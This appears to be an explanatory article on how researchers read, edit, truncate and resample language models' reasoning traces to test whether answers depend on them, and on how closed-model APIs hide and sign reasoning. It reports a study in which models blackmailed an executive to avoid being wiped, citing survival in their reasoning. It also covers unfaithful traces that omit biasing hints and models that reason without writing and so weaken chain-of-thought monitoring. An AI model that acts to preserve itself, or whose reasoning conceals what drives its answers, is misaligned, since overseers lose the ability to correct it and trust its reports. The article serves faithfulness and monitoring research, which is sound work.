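# Editing, prefilling and truncating the hidden reasoning of closed AI models

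## Reading a model's reasoning and changing it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI says its own models' working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon the approaches that don't hold up. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Programmers read traces to find out where a task went wrong, and safety researchers read them for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Both uses assume that the trace is connected to what the model does next. The most direct way to check is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

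Reading and changing a model's reasoning is easy with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It is much harder with a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's products or application programming interface (API), through which a user's software sends requests to the developer's servers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, hide the full text of their closed models' reasoning from users.

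### How a trace can affect an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far (the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written), picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. By the time the model reaches its answer, the trace is part of its input. If *q* is the question, *r* the trace and *a* the answer, the model draws its answer from the distribution P(*a* | *q*, *r*). If someone replaces *r* with a different trace *r*′, the model draws from P(*a* | *q*, *r*′) instead, which may favour a different answer. The computation is the same whether the model generated *r*′ or a person typed it.

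Read access is the ability to see *r* exactly as the model wrote it. Write access is the ability to replace *r* with *r*′, so that the model continues as if *r*′ were its own reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of medical language models, makes nearly the same distinction between a "passive readout", which looks for a diagnosis already stated in the saved text, and an "active intervention", which makes the model answer from part of a trace.

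Write access requires the model to take the inserted text as its own reasoning, so a user who tells a closed model "suppose you had reasoned as follows" doesn't thereby have it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the trace a resolution to leave out a name that almost always appears, such as Einstein. Most of the answers then omitted the name. In a smaller comparison, the model treated the omission as something the user wanted when the same kind of hint was in the user's message, but continued in the first person, as if it had made the decision itself, when the hint was in the trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of the study because the public can't access their reasoning.

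### One problem, read, edited and cut short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave a language model a multiple-choice problem about an imaginary people. Thirty percent of them own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of the whole people have at least four. In its trace, it restated the two figures, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 0.072, and chose 7.2% from the five options.

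Suppose the model had written 20% where the question has 24% and ended with a wrong answer. Anyone with read access could spot the slip and would probably blame it for the error. They may be right, but the model may also have been heading for that answer anyway and written reasoning to match, and the text would look the same in both cases.

Lanham and colleagues induced this mistake by replacing the second sentence of the correct trace with one that contained 20% and letting the model continue from there. The model calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, found that 6% wasn't an option and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, though 7.2%, the right answer, is slightly closer to 6%. The question hadn't changed, so the inserted sentence is the likely cause of the wrong answer. A single run can't confirm this, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and might have made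 the mistake without the edit. Researchers therefore repeat the run many times and compare how often the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 traces for each problem.

Researchers can also cut the trace short and make the model answer at once, which they call early answering. Here, they would keep the two sentences that restate the figures and delete the multiplication and everything after it. If the model still picks 7.2%, it didn't need to write the multiplication down. If it now picks 24%, the missing line probably affected its answer. Cutting requires write access, as inserting does, because the model has to answer from the shortened trace instead of the one it wrote. In practice both procedures also require read access, because researchers have to find the 24 to replace it with a 20, or find the multiplication to stop just before it.

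### Why reading is not enough

A reasoning trace comes before the answer but, as Lanham and colleagues point out, doesn't necessarily cause it. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after its conclusion is already settled. Models do better when they write out their reasoning, but this doesn't show that the trace causes the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the improvement: the content of the visible text, the extra computation from producing more tokens, or changes in the model's internal states that the text merely helps to organise. Reading the trace can't distinguish between them, because the text would be the same in each case.

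Sensible-looking working isn't much of a guarantee either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school-maths problems for which a program can check every step of the written working, or trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic, and their only error was to use quantities the problem didn't call for at that step. The team also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they got 82% of problems right at the difficulty levels they had trained on, mostly by solving the short ones. The models are tiny by current standards, and the team say they did not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. But the results are a reason not to assume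 that the working produced the answer just because the answer is right and the working looks fine.

The inference is also getting weaker for large models, though for a different reason. They can work out more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how hard a maths problem a model can solve with no written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from at most about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes more broadly that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to the quality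 of the base model, which is the model before later training. The better the base model predicts text, the more it can work out without writing. A model that can solve 40-minute problems with no written steps doesn't need to write out 24% of 30%, so if it does, the line may describe a calculation it would have got right anyway.

This is why researchers intervene on the reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes that if a model relies on its written reasoning, changing a line that matters to the solution should change the answer predictably. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* adds a control: giving the model the same amount of extra text without the relevant content should not have the same effect. Researchers have built several families of editing tests on this idea, but none of them proves that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process behind the answer. An answer that follows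 a planted error shows that the trace had influence, but not that the trace mentioned everything else that did. If the answer stays the same after a line is deleted, the line wasn't necessarily false, because the model may have done the same calculation internally. Lanham and colleagues offer each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, which seems a reasonable aim.

### What a user sends back to a closed model

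Researchers working with a closed model are limited to what its API accepts. Many APIs are stateless, meaning the server doesn't store the conversation between requests, so each request has to contain all of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default for Claude. The exception, still in beta, is a message thread, which Anthropic's server stores for a short time. With OpenAI's API, users can either send the full history with each request or refer to an earlier response that OpenAI has stored.

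In a stateless arrangement, the user holds the transcript and can alter it. Anthropic allows this for ordinary messages, so a developer can write earlier replies in the conversation instead of using Claude's.

Reasoning is more awkward because the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue, most often when it uses tools. A tool is a program, such as a weather service or a search engine, that the user's software runs at the model's request. The request is a tool call, and what the software sends back is a tool result. In a four-message example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris. Claude replies with some reasoning and a call to a tool named get_weather. The user's software runs the tool and returns the result, 20°C and sunny. Claude then reports the weather.

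This exchange takes two requests. The first contains only the question, while the second contains the question, Claude's reasoning and tool call, and the result. The tool result is sent as a user message although no person wrote it, so developers count turns rather than messages. Anthropic treats everything from Claude's first reply to its closing sentence as a single assistant turn, which pauses while the tool runs. A turn can have many such pauses. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini looks up a flight, learns that it is late and books a taxi, all in one turn. Anthropic requires users to send the reasoning back complete and unmodified, because Claude would otherwise have to resume a half-finished reply without the thinking that led to the tool call.

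### What encryption hides and what an authenticity check prevents

The user therefore has to carry text that the company doesn't want the user to read. To prevent this, the company encrypts the reasoning, turning it into a string of characters that only the holder of a key can decode, and keeps the key. The user can store the string and send it back, and the server then decrypts it and gives the model the original reasoning. The company may also provide a reasoning summary, a shorter account of the trace for people to read. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an outsider can tell how long a trace was without reading it.

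Encrypting a model's reasoning stops users from reading it but does not by itself stop them from replacing it. If the server accepted any text as reasoning, a user could discard the encrypted copy and write a new trace without reading the original. An authenticity check prevents this by testing whether the company's own model produced the returned copy and rejecting or ignoring anything else. A company could in principle use either protection without the other. For example, it could show users the full trace in plain text and still refuse altered versions.

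Anthropic's API returns Claude's full reasoning in encrypted form in a field called a signature, and uses the same field to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. By default, the newest Claude models leave the readable part of the reasoning blank, and the API ignores any text a user adds there. Google attaches encrypted thought signatures to Gemini's responses and tells developers to return them exactly as received.

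For the television problem, this blocks all three procedures. An outsider can't see whether a closed model wrote 24% or 20%, so they can't edit the figure. A trace they wrote themselves would fail the server's check, and so would an encrypted string cut in half. The companies impose these restrictions partly to prevent misuse and to make it harder for others to train rival models on the reasoning.

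Users can still edit much of the conversation. In the Paris example, a researcher could report 3°C and snow instead of 20°C and sun, and watch what Claude does with it. This tests how the model responds to evidence, not whether a particular line of its reasoning produced the answer. These edits have also become riskier, because some of the newest models check the text that came before the reasoning as well. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API discards a piece of reasoning if the user has rewritten an earlier tool result. Which changes can an outsider still make to a closed model's reasoning, and what do they show about whether the answer depended on it?

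## Trace-editing experiments on open models

Researchers control every token an open-weight model reads, so they can cut its reasoning trace short, reword it, replace it with dots or give it to another model. The experiments also differ in whether the model may continue reasoning afterwards, which can determine the result.

### The general form

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a notation that fits nearly all of them. Call everything the model receives before it starts to reason *x*, and the reasoning it has written so far *r*. LM is the language model, treated as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns the next one. Left alone, the model computes

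next token = LM(*x*, *r*)

and adds the result to *r*. To intervene, a researcher swaps *r* for an altered partial trace, *r̃*. The model then computes

next token = LM(*x*, *r̃*)

and carries on from there. When the reasoning ends, the model writes its answer, *y*, in the same way, from *x* and the finished trace. The altered trace can be *r* with something added at the end, *r* with one line changed, or text that has nothing to do with *r*.

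The researchers who introduced this notation wanted to make models follow instructions. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, they start the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" and let the model continue. On a test of instruction-following, such insertions raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 6.7 points, only 1.9 points more than a reminder in the user's message did.

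Tests of dependence use the same operation but compare the answers that follow *r* with those that follow *r̃*. Below, a result is positive if the edit changed the answers and null if it didn't.

### Cutting the trace short

In early answering, *r̃* is the beginning of the model's own trace, and the researcher makes the model answer from it immediately. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by today's standards. The team cut each trace at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. Their summary score is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and rises as more cuts change it. They scored inserted mistakes the same way.

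| Question set | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Early-answering score | Inserted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and on three sets of school science questions less than 10%. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that reasoning improved accuracy more. LogiQA has the second-highest scores of the eight sets, but reasoning barely improved accuracy there, so the traces must have changed answers without making them much better on balance. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, which fits the idea that a model relies less on written steps when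 it doesn't need them.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran an up-to-date version on three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model. Each input has the form

*X*ᵢ = *P* + *C*ᵢ + *S*

where *P* is the prompt, *C*ᵢ is the trace up to the end of its *i*-th sentence, and *S* is a suffix that demands an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Markers that open and close the model's reasoning go on either side of *C*ᵢ, so the model continues as if it had finished thinking. The team recorded *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence in its preferred answer at that point, and looked for the sentence with the largest rise, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

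For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence tends to settle the answer. The team call this point the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Later text had little effect on the answer, even where the model appeared to be rechecking its work.

These figures come from a selected set of traces. The team dropped every trace for a problem that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This selection is sensible for finding out where a trace matters, but it is of little use for estimating how often traces matter, because the discarded cases are the ones where the model needed its reasoning least.

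If the forced answer at a given cut matches the model's final answer, the model didn't need the rest of the text, either because it had settled on an answer or because it could do the remaining work internally. Forced answers can thus expose reasoning that is mostly for show. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares them with the guesses of a monitor that reads only the trace, and calls the reasoning performative to the extent that the forced answers predict the final answer better than the monitor does. If the forced answer differs from the final one, something after the cut mattered, but the test doesn't identify which sentence. These experiments require an interface that accepts a partial trace, closes the reasoning and lets the researcher begin the answer.

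### Planting a mistake

In the test where a model continues reasoning from a planted mistake, Lanham and colleagues had a second model write the wrong sentences, and judged at least 80% of them to be plausible mistakes. Scores on this test are higher than for early answering on every question set, but the sets rank in almost the same order. A positive result means the model built on the planted sentence. A null result used to suggest that the model was ignoring its trace, but with current reasoning models it often means the model caught the mistake.

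von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open-weight models on 600 maths problems. They made seven kinds of edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some edits were misleading, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a trace about an unrelated subject. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model continued its own edited trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

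In most cases the models were nearly perfectly robust to the edits. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. Results on science and logic problems were similar. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in these traces normally express doubt. That share rose sharply after a planted mistake and returned to normal within about five sentences.

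The team also added the word "Wait" after each edit. On logic problems, this helped most when they had inserted an unrelated opening 10% of the way into the trace, and it raised robustness there by 20.5 points. For the other six edits at that point, the gain was about 3 points or less.

The edits clearly affected the reasoning, though most of these results would look null from the final answers alone. The invented facts made the traces of QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, 18% longer and those of the smallest model 66% longer. The researchers also kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, which makes recovery more likely.

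Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems and changed a share of the numbers by between 1 and 5. They then forced an answer, so the model had no chance to recover. When they cut the trace at the commitment boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary, it kept that answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Some of this gap comes from the design, since the second condition leaves the first part of the trace unaltered.

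The two studies used different models and problems, so they can be compared only loosely. Still, models seem to repair most damage to a trace when they can keep reasoning, but often fail to when they must answer immediately. The first kind of test requires an interface that lets researchers replace text in the middle of a trace and resume the reasoning. For the second, researchers must also be able to force the model to answer.

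### Rewording the trace or replacing it with filler

A model could hide information in its choice of words or punctuation, where no reader would notice it. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the opening sentences of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the paraphrase. In their illustration, "1x2x3x4x5" becomes "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" and the answer remains 120. They left the later sentences unchanged because a trace usually ends by stating its answer, and a model that reads the answer in the paraphrase will repeat it. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the question sets, so the exact wording probably held no important information.

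von Recum and colleagues got a different result. Of their seven edits, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was supposed to be harmless and a manual comparison of 100 paraphrases with their originals supported that. They don't attribute the drop to a hidden code. Expressions of doubt fell from 15% of sentences to about 7% in the reworded text, and stayed near 8% in what the model wrote next. For seven of the nine models the traces also became shorter. The paraphrases seem to have kept the mathematics and removed the habit of checking it. A positive result on this test therefore needs a closer look before anyone concludes that a model is hiding information.

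Replacing a trace with filler text tests whether reasoning helps because of what the trace says or only because more tokens allow more computation. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace they had for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any question set and fell slightly on some, so the experiment gave no evidence that the extra computation explains the benefit of reasoning.

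Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, repeated the test on agents, models that act by issuing commands. Their agent had to archive files without touching locked ones. Background events showed that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the agent had to keep track of each file's state. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, 1.4–2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. Without reasoning, the figure was 22.8%.

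At 400 saved decision points for each of two models, the researchers then replaced the reasoning with an equal number of dots, with reasoning the model had written for another episode, or with an accurate table of where each file was and whether it was locked. None of these reproduced the benefit. The table's failure is surprising because it gave the agent the facts it had to work out. Apparently the agent needed to reason from those facts to a command.

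The choice of filler affects the result. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, asked a vision-language model questions about writing shown in a picture. The model got 53.9% right when it answered directly, 57.8% when Shi prefilled its reply with its own transcript of the writing, 51.7% with a row of dots of the same length, and 45.6% with a transcript made for another question. The mismatched transcript lowered accuracy more than the dots did, so using it as the baseline would make the measured effect of content larger.

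*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." because earlier work found that repeated dots give less reliable measurements. It scores a trace 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This version doesn't keep the amount of text fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the trace's content from the effect of the extra computation. The test is closer to early answering with none of the trace kept. All these tests require an interface that lets researchers replace the trace. Researchers who reword only the opening also need the model to continue reasoning from it, and those who replace the whole trace need to force the model to answer.

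### Deleting chosen sentences

Deletion removes particular content from a trace and keeps the rest. Shi did this with two vision-language reasoning models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Their traces usually quote the writing in the picture, reason about it and state an answer. Shi separated these parts, gave each model back a selection of them as its complete trace, and had it answer. Shi used only questions for which the model could transcribe the relevant writing. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly.

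| What remains of the trace | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Nothing | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Reasoning, including the answer | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning, with the answer removed | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Quotations, including the answer | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Quotations, with the answer removed | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| The answer alone | 62.7 | 64.4 |

Removing the answer from the trace removes nearly all the benefit. To check whether the models were just copying the answer, in which case the test would be poor evidence about reasoning, Shi used a single name as the trace. The models adopted the correct name 90% and 94% of the time, but a wrong name from the same picture only 23% and 37% of the time, so they were doing more than copying. Shi's explanation is that they check the words against the image, and can recognise a right answer that they would not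 have put into words themselves.

Deletion tests require being able to replace text in the trace. A positive result means the deleted words made a difference. After a null result, the words may have been useless, or something else in the trace may have duplicated them. If the model is allowed to keep reasoning, it may also write the deleted idea again a few lines later.

### Continuing with another model

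Researchers can also insert another model's text into a trace. In one of their seven edits, von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by a different model that does not reason before answering. The model whose trace was edited sometimes responded by writing "Wait", then concluded that the step was correct and continued.

In a further experiment, they edited a trace 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. QwQ-32B succeeded on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 97.1% when it continued those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model succeeded on 65.3% with its own traces and on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's.

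The small gain suggests that the borrowed text left most of the problem unsolved, or that the weaker model couldn't use it. Switching models later in the trace might give a different result. The experiment requires the first model's raw trace and an interface that accepts it as the second model's own reasoning.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

In resampling, the researcher deletes a sentence from the trace and everything after it, then has the model write its own replacement from that point many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Thought Anchors* to fix a flaw in early answering. Suppose a solution depends on a sentence that the model always writes eventually. If researchers force an answer before that sentence, the answer is usually wrong, so all the earlier sentences look unimportant, including the one that led the model to it.

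They define the importance of a sentence *S* as

importance(*S*) = *D*[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

*p*(*A*) is the distribution of final answers when the model continues from *S*. *T* is the sentence the model writes when it starts again just before *S*, and *A*′ is the answer it then reaches. The condition *T* ≉ *S* keeps only the runs in which the new sentence means something different, because the model often just rewords *S*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same.

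The team generated 100 continuations for each sentence in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. The traces averaged 144 sentences and came from ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Forcing the model to answer had made calculations look most important, but with resampling the most important sentences were those that set a plan or express uncertainty, including sentences that backtrack from an earlier step.

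One problem shows why the methods might disagree. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20. (The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three.) Once the model has chosen that approach, it will almost certainly do the multiplication, so the decision worth studying is the choice of approach.

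A positive result means the answers depend on whether the model says something like *S* at that point. A null result is ambiguous, because the idea may come back later in the trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) addressed this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer came back. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience.

The team applied this method to a scenario in which an AI model handling a company's email learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They studied traces that ended in blackmail, from four open-weight models. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences usually stopped reappearing after one to four rounds of deletion, and removing them completely had almost no effect on what the model did,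 even though they looked like an explanation for it. Sentences that planned how to use the affair were harder to remove, and removing them changed the model's behavior more. An ordinary deletion test that ignored the return of deleted ideas could have missed this contrast. When the team used the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

### Text the model would not have written

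Most of these edits put text in the trace that the model would not have written there. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to the strange text, so the change may not show how it uses its normal reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggested this as a reason why dots sometimes lowered accuracy. Conversely, if a model recognises an inserted sentence as out of place and ignores it, the sentence will seem to have no influence, even though the same thought in the model's own words might have changed the answer. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) directly tests whether models can tell that someone has altered their reasoning.

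Macar and colleagues measured how much this matters. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's trace or a different run of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning.

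Handwritten (off-policy) sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled (on-policy) sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The difference was smaller in the lines immediately after the insertion, where 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones led to a change of plan in the blackmail scenario. The handwritten sentences evidently did affect the model's reasoning, but their influence seems to have faded before the final decision.

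Resampling answers this objection well, because the model itself wrote the text before and after the chosen sentence, so it has nothing strange to react to. However, researchers can only test thoughts that the model is reasonably likely to have. If a model would almost never write "I should refuse" at some point, they may need thousands of attempts to find one example, or may have to write it themselves, which brings back the original problem. Researchers also select sentences by numerical similarity of meaning, and a sentence that expresses doubt in the model's own words may also introduce a new fact or a different plan. Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation the main limit. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,000 runs.

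Resampling does not establish that a trace is faithful either. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions accompanied by a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they found a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the same model the question without the hint, together with the first part of that trace, and had it continue 100 times. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rate usually didn't jump at any single sentence. The trace therefore strongly influenced the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint that had biased it.

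Mouseli and Moayedi used transplants as another way to avoid strange text. They gave their file-moving agent reasoning written for an almost identical history, in which one file's lock had a different value. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history, still in view, contradicted it. This is fairly strong evidence that the agent's actions depend on its reasoning, because the transplanted text is ordinary and coherent and is wrong only about the case at hand. The result also differs from the nearly perfect recovery on maths problems, possibly because the agent received finished reasoning and had no room to check it, although the tasks and models differ too.

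### What an interface must allow

Besides read access, which most of them need, these tests depend on five powers, which an open-weight model gives to anyone who runs it.

- Insert text. The model must treat words it didn't write as part of its own trace. Some methods need little else. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPilot*, searched automatically for opening lines that improve a model's behaviour, and cut one model's score on a test of harmful output from 27.0% to 0.7%. Transplants and steps written by another model also depend on this power.
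- Replace text. Planted mistakes, paraphrases, filler and deletions all require the researcher to remove some of the original trace as well as to supply what takes its place.
- Stop at a chosen token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, pause a model when it writes a word such as "wait", add feedback from a person or another model, and let it resume. For early answering, researchers can instead let the model finish and cut the trace afterwards, provided the interface accepts the shortened version.
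- Force an answer. The researcher must be able to close the reasoning and start the answer, as in early answering, complete replacement with filler and Shi's deletions. Without this power a model may simply write the missing steps again.
- Branch from a chosen token. Resampling requires many continuations from exactly the same partial trace. Of the five powers, this is the only one that a company could offer without letting users stop, shorten or rewrite the reasoning that the model continues from.

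## When outsiders could read closed models' raw reasoning

Almost all of these tests begin with a trace that the researcher has read. Between February and May 2025, outsiders could read the raw traces of the newest Claude and Gemini reasoning models, and some had been reading Gemini's since December 2024. But they could not edit the traces, so researchers who wanted to know what drove the answers had to change the question and see how that affected the trace and the answer.

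### How raw traces gave way to summaries

OpenAI never showed the raw traces of the o-series, its first reasoning models. Users saw a summary written by a model instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024, lists user experience and competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the traces. OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring them for signs of manipulation. That meant not training the model to make the traces presentable, and OpenAI didn't want users to see them unpolished.

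Google was more open at first. In December 2024, it released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its first instructions for developers described a reply in two parts, the thoughts and the response, with a flag that let software tell them apart. A later version of the instructions, Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, required developers to request the thoughts with a setting called include_thoughts.

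Near the end of January 2025, the setting stopped working. In *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the thoughts had disappeared overnight. A Google employee replied that the company had decided to show them only in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Siddharth_Deshpande posted there on 31 January after running 100 queries without getting any thoughts, so the change came that day or shortly before. The API had exposed the traces for about six weeks. In another thread, *Has the API changed in gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-01-21*, a user who had been comparing Gemini with R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved all the work to R1.

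AI Studio continued to show raw thoughts, including those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. People could read them on the website but couldn't collect them automatically through the API. On May 23, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) announced in *Gemini API I/O updates* that the API would return summaries of the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash, and that AI Studio now showed summaries instead of raw thoughts.

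The summaries were an improvement for API users, who had been getting nothing, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement from the same month presents them as a gain in transparency. But AI Studio users posted many complaints in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. A Google product lead replied there that the wish for raw thoughts was reasonable and that the model still reasoned with its full thoughts. Another reply from Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug their prompts.

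Anthropic began showing users its models' raw reasoning on 24 February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), users could see the model's thinking "in raw form", except for rare passages that the company would encrypt because they covered subjects such as dangerous weapons. Anthropic called the visible thinking a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models.

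The Claude 4 models followed on 22 May, a day before Google's post. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* said that a smaller model would condense long traces, but that this was necessary only about 5% of the time because most traces were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed raw traces could ask the sales department about a "Developer Mode". But the documentation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on the day of the release, described what the API returned for Claude 4 models simply as a summary of the full thinking. Users who received a short piece of reasoning therefore had conflicting accounts of whether it was the full trace or a summary.

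Some users kept raw access after that day because Anthropic continued to offer Claude 3.7. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells access to Claude. Its January 2026 page *Differences in thinking across model versions* still lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

### Reading without writing

Outsiders could read this reasoning but couldn't change it. Anthropic signed each block of Claude 3.7's thinking so that the API could check that Claude had written it. Developers also couldn't prefill the model's reply (supply its opening words) while thinking was on.

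It is less clear whether developers could give edited thoughts back to the model through Google's early interface. According to Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking would "by default" not pass thoughts from one turn of a conversation to the next, so by default it would not have read a developer's edits to the last turn's thoughts. The phrase suggests there might have been another option, but neither version of the instructions describes one, or any way for a developer to send thoughts back.

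Developers could write the model's earlier answers. For one test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) inserted an answer that the model would not normally give, as though it had already given it, and asked it to reconsider. When Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking stuck with the planted answer, its reasoning never mentioned the influence. This is fairly close to editing a reasoning trace, but the inserted text was a finished answer, and the model wrote all of its new reasoning itself.

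### Changing the question instead

In most of their tests, Chua and Evans changed the question. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and added a cue pointing to one option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued option. A second model then judged whether the trace acknowledged that the cue had changed the answer, rather than just repeating the cue.

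Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking acknowledged the professor in 68% of these cases, compared with 59% for R1 and 47% for QwQ-32B-Preview, another open-weight reasoning model. The best model without reasoning training did so in 13%. The rate depended heavily on the cue, as Gemini's results show.

| Cue | Switches that Gemini's trace acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 68 |
| A worked example with a wrong label | 49 |
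| A long argument for one option | 47 |
| A black square next to one option, as in the examples | 35 |
| An answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0 |

This design works without write access because the researchers know what they changed. If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, the cue is the likely reason, and they can look for it in the trace. But models also switched answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in wording, while the cues typically caused switches in 10–30% of cases. So for the weaker cues, a fair number of switches may have had nothing to do with the cue, and a trace that didn't mention it may have been accurate.

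The harder problem is that a cue can reach the answer by two routes. With *q*, *r* and *a* again standing for the question, the trace and the answer,

P(*a* | *q*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *q*) · P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

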